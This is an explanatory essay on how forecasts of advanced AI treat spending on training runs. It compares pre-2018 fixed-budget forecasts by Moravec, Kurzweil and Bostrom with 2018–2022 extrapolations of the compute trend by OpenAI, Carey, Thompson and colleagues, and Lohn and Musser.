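# AI spending and training-run size: what older forecasts assumed and what was spent

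## How spending enters an AI forecast, and what can be counted

Developers train modern artificial intelligence (AI) models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well on a large body of data. Researchers call this work compute and measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Because compute costs money, many forecasts of advanced AI include a forecast of spending. Forecasters writing before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 had to guess how much a developer would one day pay to train a single model. If they guessed too low and the rest of their reasoning was right, they predicted that advanced AI would arrive later than it should.

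Several of these forecasts estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument for tying that date to a budget is that money buys compute, and AI improves with more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives three reasons for focusing on compute in its guide to the best-known forecast of this type, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Many of the methods behind recent AI had existed for decades but became competitive only once researchers could run them on far more compute. Experiments also show fairly regular gains as training runs grow. And compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

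None of this proves that compute is the main obstacle, and Epoch AI lists that premise among those a reader can question. Cotra asked when an AI project could afford the necessary computation. The finished system could arrive later than that because of regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck, or earlier because of a better method.

### The identity

The problem then splits in two: how much compute the system would need, and when somebody could afford that much. Answers to the second part rest on one identity:

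> affordable effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

The compute requirement is the forecaster's estimate of the FLOP needed to train the system. The forecast date is the first year in which the left-hand side reaches that requirement.

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on this kind of forecasting, describes the money term as what governments or organisations would pay for the final training run, the one large computation that produces the model, excluding earlier experiments. The relevant figure is willingness to spend, the most that any developer would pay for such a run in a given year, so a single company can raise it regardless of what others spend.

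FLOP per dollar rises when chips get faster at the same price or cheaper at the same speed. Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If better methods have cut the compute needed to a tenth of what it was in a base year, 10²⁶ FLOP today achieve as much as 10²⁷ FLOP did then, so the effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute requirement also has to be in base-year FLOP, or the forecaster counts the same progress twice.

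A hypothetical example shows how much spending can matter to a forecast. Suppose the most expensive run today costs $100 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The system being forecast needs 10³⁰ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every two years. If spending stays constant, these two trends close the gap in a little under fifteen years. If spending also doubles every year, the gap closes in seven years, and the final run costs about $12.8 billion.

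### One run, three prices

The cost of a training run can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a company buys 100,000 accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, for $3 billion, or $30,000 each, including each chip's share of the server and the network. To account for these parts, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, multiplied the price of a bare chip by about 1.64 for the rest of its server and by a further 1.23 for the links between servers, roughly doubling it.

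The company then trains a model on the whole cluster for three months. Afterwards it still owns the chips, so charging all $3 billion to one model would be odd. Amortised cost charges the run only for the part of the hardware's purchase price that belongs to the time the run occupies it, plus energy. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the simplest formula for the hardware part:

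> hardware cost = (training time ÷ hardware life) × number of chips × price per chip

If the hardware lasts four years, a three-month run takes up one sixteenth of its life, so the run's share of the hardware cost is $187.5 million. Energy adds about $18 million if each accelerator and its cooling draw one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The four-year life is a choice; Epoch AI assumed two years in that 2023 work, which would double the hardware charge to $375 million. Cottier and colleagues instead assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, in line with how quickly newer chips improve in performance per dollar, and charged a run for the value lost during training. Their method gives about $240 million if the cluster is new when training starts and about $175 million if it is a year old.

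A company that owns no chips would need to rent 219 million chip-hours to use 100,000 accelerators for three months. In an estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI used about $2 an hour as the general price for an H100, then a leading Nvidia accelerator. At that rate, the rental would cost about $440 million. Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 an hour gives a cost of $330 million to $660 million.

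All these figures describe the same computation. Its size in FLOP is the number of chip-hours, times the seconds per hour, times the chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu (2026) used the same relation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to convert FLOP to dollars. If the chip's peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and training achieves a quarter of it, the invented run performs about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

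| How the run is priced | Dollars | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole cluster | $3 billion | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Amortised over four years, before energy | $190 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cloud rental at $2 per chip-hour | $440 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Dollars times FLOP per dollar gives the same total in every row, so a forecaster can use any row in the identity. But taking the dollars from one row and the FLOP per dollar from another gives the wrong total. For example, if a forecaster takes a news report that a company "spent $3 billion" on a model and multiplies that figure by an amortised 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the result is about sixteen times the compute the run actually used.

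Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost $40 million, counting amortised hardware and energy. Across the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on amortised costs. They expected rental prices to overstate what large developers pay, because those developers mostly own their hardware or negotiate private deals, and public prices include the cloud company's margin.

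Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models with independently known costs, and the results were mixed. For BLOOM, an openly published language model, the project's budget implied that the final run cost about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of roughly $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training logbook implied $1.98 million, above both the amortised estimate of $0.7 million and the rental estimate of $1.5 million. Two small models are weak evidence, but neither suggests that amortised estimates are too high. Cottier and colleagues trust an individual amortised estimate only to within a factor of three or four, and they are less confident about models trained on Google's own chips, which have no sale price.

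Inflation distorts comparisons less, but it always makes later spending look larger against an old forecast than it was, and the forecaster look more cautious. At 3% a year, prices rise by about a third in a decade, so a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost $134 million at the end. Cotra used 2020 dollars, while Cottier and colleagues used 2023 dollars. Such sums need converting to dollars of the same year before they are compared, and so does the FLOP-per-dollar figure.

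### From the run to the company

The final run is the smallest of four sums often called "AI spending". The next is development cost, which covers everything a developer spends to produce a model: the final run, experiments and failed attempts, salaries and data. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was thin. The developers of OPT-175B had reported a total roughly twice the largest run, and smaller models took about 63% of the compute in the BLOOM project. For GPT-4, the multiplier raises the hardware cost to $90 million. Staff costs, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of development cost in the four models they examined. These totals still leave out the purchase of training data and the data-centre buildings.

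A laboratory's yearly compute bill is a broader measure that covers every model under development, research that leads to no model, and inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI paid this money to cloud companies, since it owned little hardware. The research and development figure is partly a guess about bookkeeping. Press reports gave $1 billion of research compute "amortized over multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion.

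Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated rental price of the final runs behind released models. Final runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending in order to sell shares. All three figures are below the minimum of one quarter implied by a multiplier of 1.2 to 4. Much of the difference is probably because Cottier and colleagues counted the compute behind one model, while Denain and Wu divided by a company's entire research spending. The two measures also use different units, FLOP and dollars, and a dollar buys fewer FLOP in experiments than in final runs because experiments leave chips idle more often.

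The ratio also shifts over time, so yearly spending is a poor guide to the size of the largest run. OpenAI used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

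Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports a bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers. It estimates that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion. These figures do not show how much a single training run cost.

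Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. It is the widest measure and the one least directly tied to the identity. The hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, spend the most. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and Meta is commonly included. Their capex pays for training, for serving users and for ordinary cloud computing unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 newsletter by Josh You titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)".

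Capex also records the full purchase at once, as in the $3 billion row of the table, though the hardware may be used for years. Adding up different companies' spending can count the same hardware twice. Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, so the same chips appear first in Microsoft's capex and then, in instalments, in OpenAI's compute bill.

### Starting level, growth rate and ceiling

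A forecaster who has chosen the right quantity can still get its starting level, growth rate or upper limit wrong. These errors affect the result by different amounts, as the hypothetical seven-year forecast shows.

If the most expensive run today really costs $1 billion and the forecaster wrote $100 million, the true date is a little over five years away instead of seven. This tenfold error shifts the date by less than two years because, with all three trends running, effective compute grows almost fourfold a year. On a fixed budget, the same error shifts the date by nearly four years. Confusing purchase price with amortised cost, a sixteenfold difference, moves the seven-year date by about two years.

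An error in the growth rate compounds. If spending doubles every two years instead of every year, the wait lengthens from seven years to nine and a half. By the seventh year, the largest run costs $1.1 billion on the slower path and $12.8 billion on the faster one, though both started at the same cost. A fixed budget is the extreme case, with zero growth.

The spending ceiling is the most a forecast allows a run to cost, often expressed as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Its effect depends on how much compute the system requires. In the invented example, a ceiling of $1 billion delays the system's arrival from seven years to eleven, while a ceiling of $100 billion changes nothing because the system arrives before spending gets that high. If the requirement is raised to 10³⁴ FLOP, unlimited doubling of spending reaches it in fourteen years, with a single run that costs $1.6 trillion.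 Forecasters impose ceilings because few people would call that affordable. With a ceiling of $10 billion, the same system takes twenty-two years. A run that costs more than the ceiling shows that the ceiling was too low, but as long as spending stays well below it, nobody can tell from the record whether the forecaster set it too low.

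## Before 2018: forecasts that assumed a roughly fixed budget

Several well-known forecasts of machine intelligence from the 1970s to the 2000s held spending constant. The forecaster estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second, chose a price for a computer, and extrapolated the historical fall in computing prices to find when that amount would buy a machine as fast as the brain.

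These forecasters priced a machine to run a mind, whereas later forecasters priced the training run that produces the mind. The dollar figures are therefore purchase prices for hardware, and the compute requirement is a speed in operations per second rather than a total in FLOP.

### Moravec's falling price

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated this calculation over three decades. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that matching a brain would take about a million PDP-10s, the computers then standard in AI laboratories, or roughly 10¹² instructions per second. A small machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, after which a million dollars would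 buy the equivalent of a million such machines. At the original price, a billion dollars would have bought a million of them immediately, not counting the cost of linking them together.

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) calculated that 10,000 of the best scientific computers should match a person. At $10 million each, they would cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". He expected that, with prices falling tenfold every five years, a single $10 million machine would be enough by the start of the twenty-first century.

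In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised the brain estimate to 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He explained the method in his essay *After Life*. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, produces about a million results ten times a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. *Mind Children* predicted that, if the price trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the required speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By these figures, spending a ten-thousandth as much meant waiting about twenty years longer.

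In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by volume alone. He got 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already do a few million MIPS, and he thought supercomputers a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

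In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described these changes as a series of disappointments about funding. He recalled that he had first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, taking about ten years and a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected instead a supercomputer effort like those of the nuclear weapons laboratories, with a wait of about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he assumed a $10,000 computer and eventually a $1,000 one. He may have remembered the changes as more gradual than they were, since in 1976 he was already assuming a budget of only a million dollars.

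Still, the smaller budget accounts for most of the delay between his 1978 and 1998 forecasts. He cut the assumed price of the machine from $10 million to $1,000 and raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. At the 1978 rate of price decline, the first change adds twenty years and the second adds ten, which moves the date from about 2000 to about 2030.

### Kurzweil and Bostrom

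In books published in 1999 and 2005, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology writer, forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much in about twenty years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10¹⁶ and expected that much to cost $1,000 in about 2023 and one cent by about 2037.

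According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil based his mid-2040s date for the "Singularity" on all the computing hardware that the world would produce in a year, not on the $1,000 machine alone. His date is therefore partly a forecast of total spending on computers, and it assumes no particular budget for any one AI project.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecast on the most expensive computers, such as one that the US government had ordered for nuclear weapons work, which cost $94 million. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower estimate for the brain and 10¹⁷, enough to simulate every neuron separately, as the upper one. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speeds doubled every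 12 or 18 months.

Bostrom then allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines, or less if funding agencies came to appreciate AI's potential. At his doubling times, a ten-year lag corresponds to a budget 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so he was in effect assuming that an AI laboratory would spend roughly $100,000 to $1 million. In a postscript from 2000 he chose a higher figure, writing that what mattered was how much computing power "say, 100 million dollars" could buy. He expected AI funding to increase once AI reached human level, but that increase would come too late to affect the dates he was estimating.

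Later forecasts used the same method. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million computer could first emulate a brain, as quoted in Grace (2015). For a model needing 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, their earliest estimates were 2019 for supercomputers and 2042 for commodity computers.

| Forecast | Price of the machine | Brain estimate, operations per second | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
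| Moravec, 1976 | $1 million | about 10¹² | about 1986 |
| Moravec, 1978 | $10 million | about 10¹² | about 2000 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | $10 million | 10¹³ | before 2010 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | $1,000 | 10¹³ | by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | tens of millions of dollars | 10¹⁴ | about 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 | 10¹⁴ | before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | about $100 million | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 |
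| Bostrom, 1998 | about $100 million | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 | 10¹⁶ | about 2023 |

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec had a historical reason to take budgets seriously. He argued in a 1998 essay that the computers available to AI programs had barely improved between 1960 and 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, which provided a good fraction of one MIPS. In the 1960s they used machines that cost a few million dollars and ran at about the same speed. In the early 1980s many groups bought a $100,000 Vax that ran at one MIPS. A $10,000 workstation could match that speed by the middle of the decade, and a $1,000 personal computer could by 1990.

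FLOP per dollar rose and spending per machine fell by about the same factor, so computing power per machine hardly changed. Moravec blamed the fall in spending on the end of the post-Sputnik funding boom, cuts in military research after the Vietnam War, and a growing number of research groups sharing modest sums. After 1990 machines could not get much cheaper, and the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. He connected this growth with the arrival of programs that could read text and recognise speech. His account is an early argument that the pace of AI progress depends on spending as well as hardware.

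Some researchers saw no need for larger machines. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file stored under McCarthy's initials, states the same view and expresses doubt that even a billionfold increase in processing power would be enough with the ideas of the time. It concedes, however, that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. If McCarthy was right, larger budgets would have made little difference. His view may also have helped keep budgets small, since Moravec considered it a minor reason why AI had so little computer power.

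Moravec's best example of an exception is computer chess. Companies lent their fastest machines to chess programmers because the matches brought publicity, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec rated Deep Blue's specialised chips at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, thousands of times the computing power available to an ordinary AI program.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the wider argument. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought those problems needed fast computers, and had chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge. Progress in chess therefore need not carry over to the problems they chose. He also asked whether progress depended on how powerful the typical researcher's computer was. If it did, he argued, funders could speed it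 up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

Moravec answered Hanson with a worked example. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer costing another $100,000 a year, for a total of $200 million a year. Each computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so success comes in year 20. If funders keep only 125 researchers and spend the savings on hardware, the machines are ready in year 17. With ten researchers, each using a $10 million-a-year supercomputer, they are ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model still needed a rule for how the rate of successful trials depends on machines and researchers.

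This example assumes a fixed budget divided between people and computers. Keeping all 1,000 researchers and giving each a $10 million machine would have cost about $10 billion a year. Without adjusting for inflation, that is close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2025.

### What a thousandfold budget is worth

When prices halve, a fixed budget buys twice as much computing, and doubling the budget has the same effect. The time that a larger budget saves is therefore:

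> years saved = price-halving time × log₂(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)

A thousandfold increase in budget is about ten doublings, so if computing prices halve every 18 months, it brings the forecast date forward by about 15 years. Kurzweil's two prices, $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, imply halving roughly every ten months, which reduces the shift to a little over eight years. If prices halve only every two and a half years, the shift is 25 years. An error in the assumed budget therefore changes the date less when a forecast assumes that prices fall faster.

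Fifteen years is a large error even for these forecasts. Bostrom's two brain estimates also differ by a factor of a thousand, and that difference moves his dates by 11 to 16 years.

The room for a larger budget depends on the price each forecaster started from. Cottier and colleagues' $800 million for the GPT-4 hardware is eight times Bostrom's $100 million and 800,000 times Kurzweil's $1,000. If prices halve every 18 months, a budget eight times larger buys the same computing power four and a half years earlier, and one 800,000 times larger buys it about 29 years earlier. Adjusting for inflation would shrink both differences somewhat.

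Moravec knew that spending more could bring the forecast date forward, but he did not think it would do so by much. In his replies in the peer commentary, he contrasted the exponential growth of computer power with "the merely linear increases bought by money". His contrast holds for a single budget increase, which moves the date once. But budgets can also grow exponentially, and they then bring the date forward in the same way as falling prices.

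The formula also assumes that a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the useful speed, which was often untrue in the early 1990s. The processors in a 4,096-processor Connection Machine communicated so slowly that Moravec could never get his robot program to run at more than about 40 MIPS on it, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop computer.

### The case for a consumer price

Moravec and Kurzweil were mainly trying to predict when machine intelligence would become cheap and widespread in ordinary homes and workplaces, and a $1,000 machine is a sensible yardstick for that. A robot that replaces a worker has to cost less than the worker. In Moravec's example, the ten researchers might succeed in year 14, but the public would wait several more years, because few uses justify spending $10 million a year on one AI.

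It is a poor guide to when the first such system might appear. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer "to develop one ersatz-human" when people were plentiful. Yet in the same essay he expected manufacturers to train robots on large central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into every robot they sold. If the robot's computer costs $1,000, the central computer would cost about $1 million at the same price per operation, and that cost would be spread over every copy.

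David Villa, another contributor to the commentary, made a related objection. He argued that if spending $20 million could bring a machine close to human-level intelligence, spending $30 million or $40 million might take it further, and those machines could help build cheaper and better ones. Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed it would pay off. He preferred working patiently towards AI around 2020 to campaigning for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner.

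This held up as a prediction of what funders would do over the next few years. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. That met the brain estimate in *Mind Children* several years before 2010 and for less than the $10 million he had allowed. Bostrom noted in another postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the higher estimate of 10¹⁴ in 2005. Moravec wrote that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics work, and in 2008 Bostrom saw no major breakthrough in general AI. Hardly anyone had tried to build a general AI on such machines, so their arrival did not test whether the brain estimates were high enough.

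Moravec expected budgets to grow eventually. In 1998 he wrote that Microsoft or another company might decide to give its researchers far more computer power, which would speed up the work somewhat, though not in proportion to the added power. He also hoped mass-market utility robots would take off within a decade, and thought market forces would then "generate investment dwarfing any government program".

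## 2018 to early 2022: extrapolating the compute trend until the money runs out

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Chips had improved far less, so developers were evidently spending much more on each run. Forecasters could no longer assume a fixed budget, as Moravec had when he asked when a given sum would buy enough compute. Those who responded to OpenAI asked instead when growth in compute would cost more than anyone could pay.

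### OpenAI's trend line

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, plotted the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. Each had used a lot of compute for its time, and enough detail had been published to estimate how much. The series runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that drew attention to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs from 2017 by Google's laboratory DeepMind.

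OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. If training ran at a third of that speed, the total is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × ⅓, or about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is small next to a 300,000-fold increase.

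The fitted line doubles every 3.4 months, which means compute grows roughly tenfold a year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the first edition of the analysis, which gave 3.5 months, and later writers use both figures. The difference is minor, since the faster rate gives about 40% more compute after five years. If compute had doubled every two years, as transistor density does under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the period.

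OpenAI credited some of the growth to chips built for neural networks, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortised cost was much lower. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could last several more years. It said that "absolute limits remain far away" because companies used most of their chips to run finished models and could move some of them to training, and because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

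If training compute grew tenfold a year, spending would soon reach those limits. The cost of hardware would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in 5.3 years if prices stayed constant, and in just over seven years if FLOP per dollar improved tenfold every four years.

### Carey's two ceilings

Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, used a starting cost, a growth rate and a spending ceiling to estimate when the trend would become unaffordable.

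Carey took the cost of AlphaGo Zero as his starting point, at about $10 million including the experiments before the final run. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the same chips for the final run at Google's public prices would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of the public price, which gives about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment.

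Compute was rising tenfold in just under a year, while FLOP per dollar improved tenfold every four years on the long-run trend and every twelve years in recent data. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Most of the growth in compute therefore came from higher spending.

Carey assumed that a government might spend up to $200 billion on one experiment and a company up to $20 billion. The government ceiling was about 1% of US GDP, roughly the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Cotra also used that share in 2020. The company ceiling was close to the yearly research and development budgets of Amazon and Google. Starting from $10 million in July 2018, the trend would reach the company ceiling between early 2022 and early 2023, and the government ceiling between mid-2023 and mid-2024. If specialised chips made compute another thousand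 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey stressed that these dates were upper bounds on how long the trend could last.

His growth rate contains a small algebra slip. Subtracting the yearly improvement in prices from the yearly growth in compute gives:

> years per tenfold rise in cost = 1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/12) ≈ 1.05

With the faster fall in prices, the answer is 1.28 years. The correction brings the government ceiling forward by four to six months.

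OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had recently told a House committee that the company expected the compute trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction. By his figures, private companies would have dropped out by then, and a government could keep up for only about another year.

Carey also asked what developers could train before the money ran out. One of his milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, to roughly represent growing up. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected, this takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,860. If the trend continued, training runs would reach the milestone in about three and a half years, around the end of 2021. Anyone who took the milestone as the compute required for human-level AI would have forecast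 a very early date for it, though Carey did not present it as such a forecast.

Another essay that AI Impacts published cited Carey's point about financial limits and cautioned against reading OpenAI's data as evidence that far more capable systems were close. It gave the example of drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially while progress has stayed steady. By analogy, rising training costs could mean that each improvement in AI was getting more expensive.

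### What a lower error rate would cost

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to measure the increase in cost. They noted that for decades the compute used by neural networks had grown roughly as fast as the compute a dollar could buy, so the cost of running them had stayed about the same. Graphics chips then brought a gain of about 35-fold. Much of the later growth came from running more chips for longer. AlexNet trained on two chips, while NoisyStudent, a leading image classifier of 2019, trained on about 1,000 for six days.

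"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" used data from 1,058 papers to estimate how compute rises as error rates fall. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best error rate was 11.5%, at a training cost of about $1 million. The paper estimated that reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion and reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world's yearly output.

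These prices depend heavily on the fitted curve. When Thompson and colleagues estimated compute from hardware and training time, they found that it grew with about the fourteenth power of performance. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is an improvement by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000, which raises a $1 million cost to roughly the published $100 billion. When they instead counted the operations in a single pass through the network, they got the ninth power, which multiplies the cost by 2.3⁹, or about 1,800, and gives $1.8 billion. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and gives $10¹⁹ for the same target.

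The prices are also based on the hardware of the time and no algorithmic progress. In the ImageNet data, three years of better algorithms appeared to have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held, algorithms alone would close a 100,000-fold gap in 15 years, with no increase in spending. Thompson and colleagues doubted that this rate applied fully to the best models.

In "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the sums they projected. They gave no spending ceiling and no year in which growth would stop, but concluded that progress on current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". They argued that continued progress would need much more efficient methods, whether within deep learning or outside it.

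### A training run that costs more than US GDP

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, returned to OpenAI's line and extended it until a single run cost more than the yearly output of the United States. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Their main calculation takes five steps:

1. At Google's public prices, one petaflop/s-day on its TPU v3 chips cost about $450, assuming that the chips ran at full speed.
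2. By the end of 2021 the trend line stood at just over a million petaflop/s-days, so a run on the line would cost about $450 million.
3. US GDP was about $21.4 trillion in 2019. Growing at 3% a year, it reaches about $26 trillion in 2026.
4. $26 trillion is about 58,000 times $450 million, or 15.8 doublings.
5. At 3.4 months each, 15.8 doublings take 54 months, which ends in June 2026.

On the way, the projected cost passes $3.5 billion in October 2022, the price of the National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory. In October 2024 it passes $450 billion, the modern equivalent of the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

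Falling compute prices delay the crossing only slightly. If FLOP per dollar doubles every four years, cost doubles every 3.7 months instead of every 3.4, and the crossing moves to November 2026. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, it moves to May 2027. The choice of ceiling also makes little difference, since a ceiling of one-thousandth of GDP brings the date forward by less than three years.

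CSET's *AI and Compute* also compared the trend with the supply of chips. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI accelerators entered data centres each year, which was probably too high. By December 2025, a training run that followed the trend would need every data-centre accelerator in the world for three years. A tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year.

| Analysis | Starting cost | Growth | Ceiling | When the trend must break |
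|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars | Compute ×10 a year | None set; notes $1 trillion a year of world hardware spending | No date; could last "several more years" |
| Carey, 2018, company | $10 million | Cost ×10 every 1.1–1.4 years | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, 2018, government | $10 million | Cost ×10 every 1.1–1.4 years | $200 billion | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
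| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | About $1 million for 11.5% error on ImageNet | Depends on the target error rate | None | No date |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $450 million on the trend line at the end of 2021 | Cost ×2 every 3.4 months | US GDP | June 2026; expected by about 2024 |

### GPT-3 and the refitted trend

The $450 million starting cost was hypothetical, because actual training runs had already fallen behind the trend line. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser's line was at 20,000 on the same date, five and a half times as much. At their prices, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million and a run on the line $9.4 million. They thought $4.6 million was probably closer to GPT-3's true cost. That estimate came from Lambda Labs, a company that rents out graphics chips, and allowed for chips running below full speed. On the same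 basis, a run on the line would have cost about $25 million.

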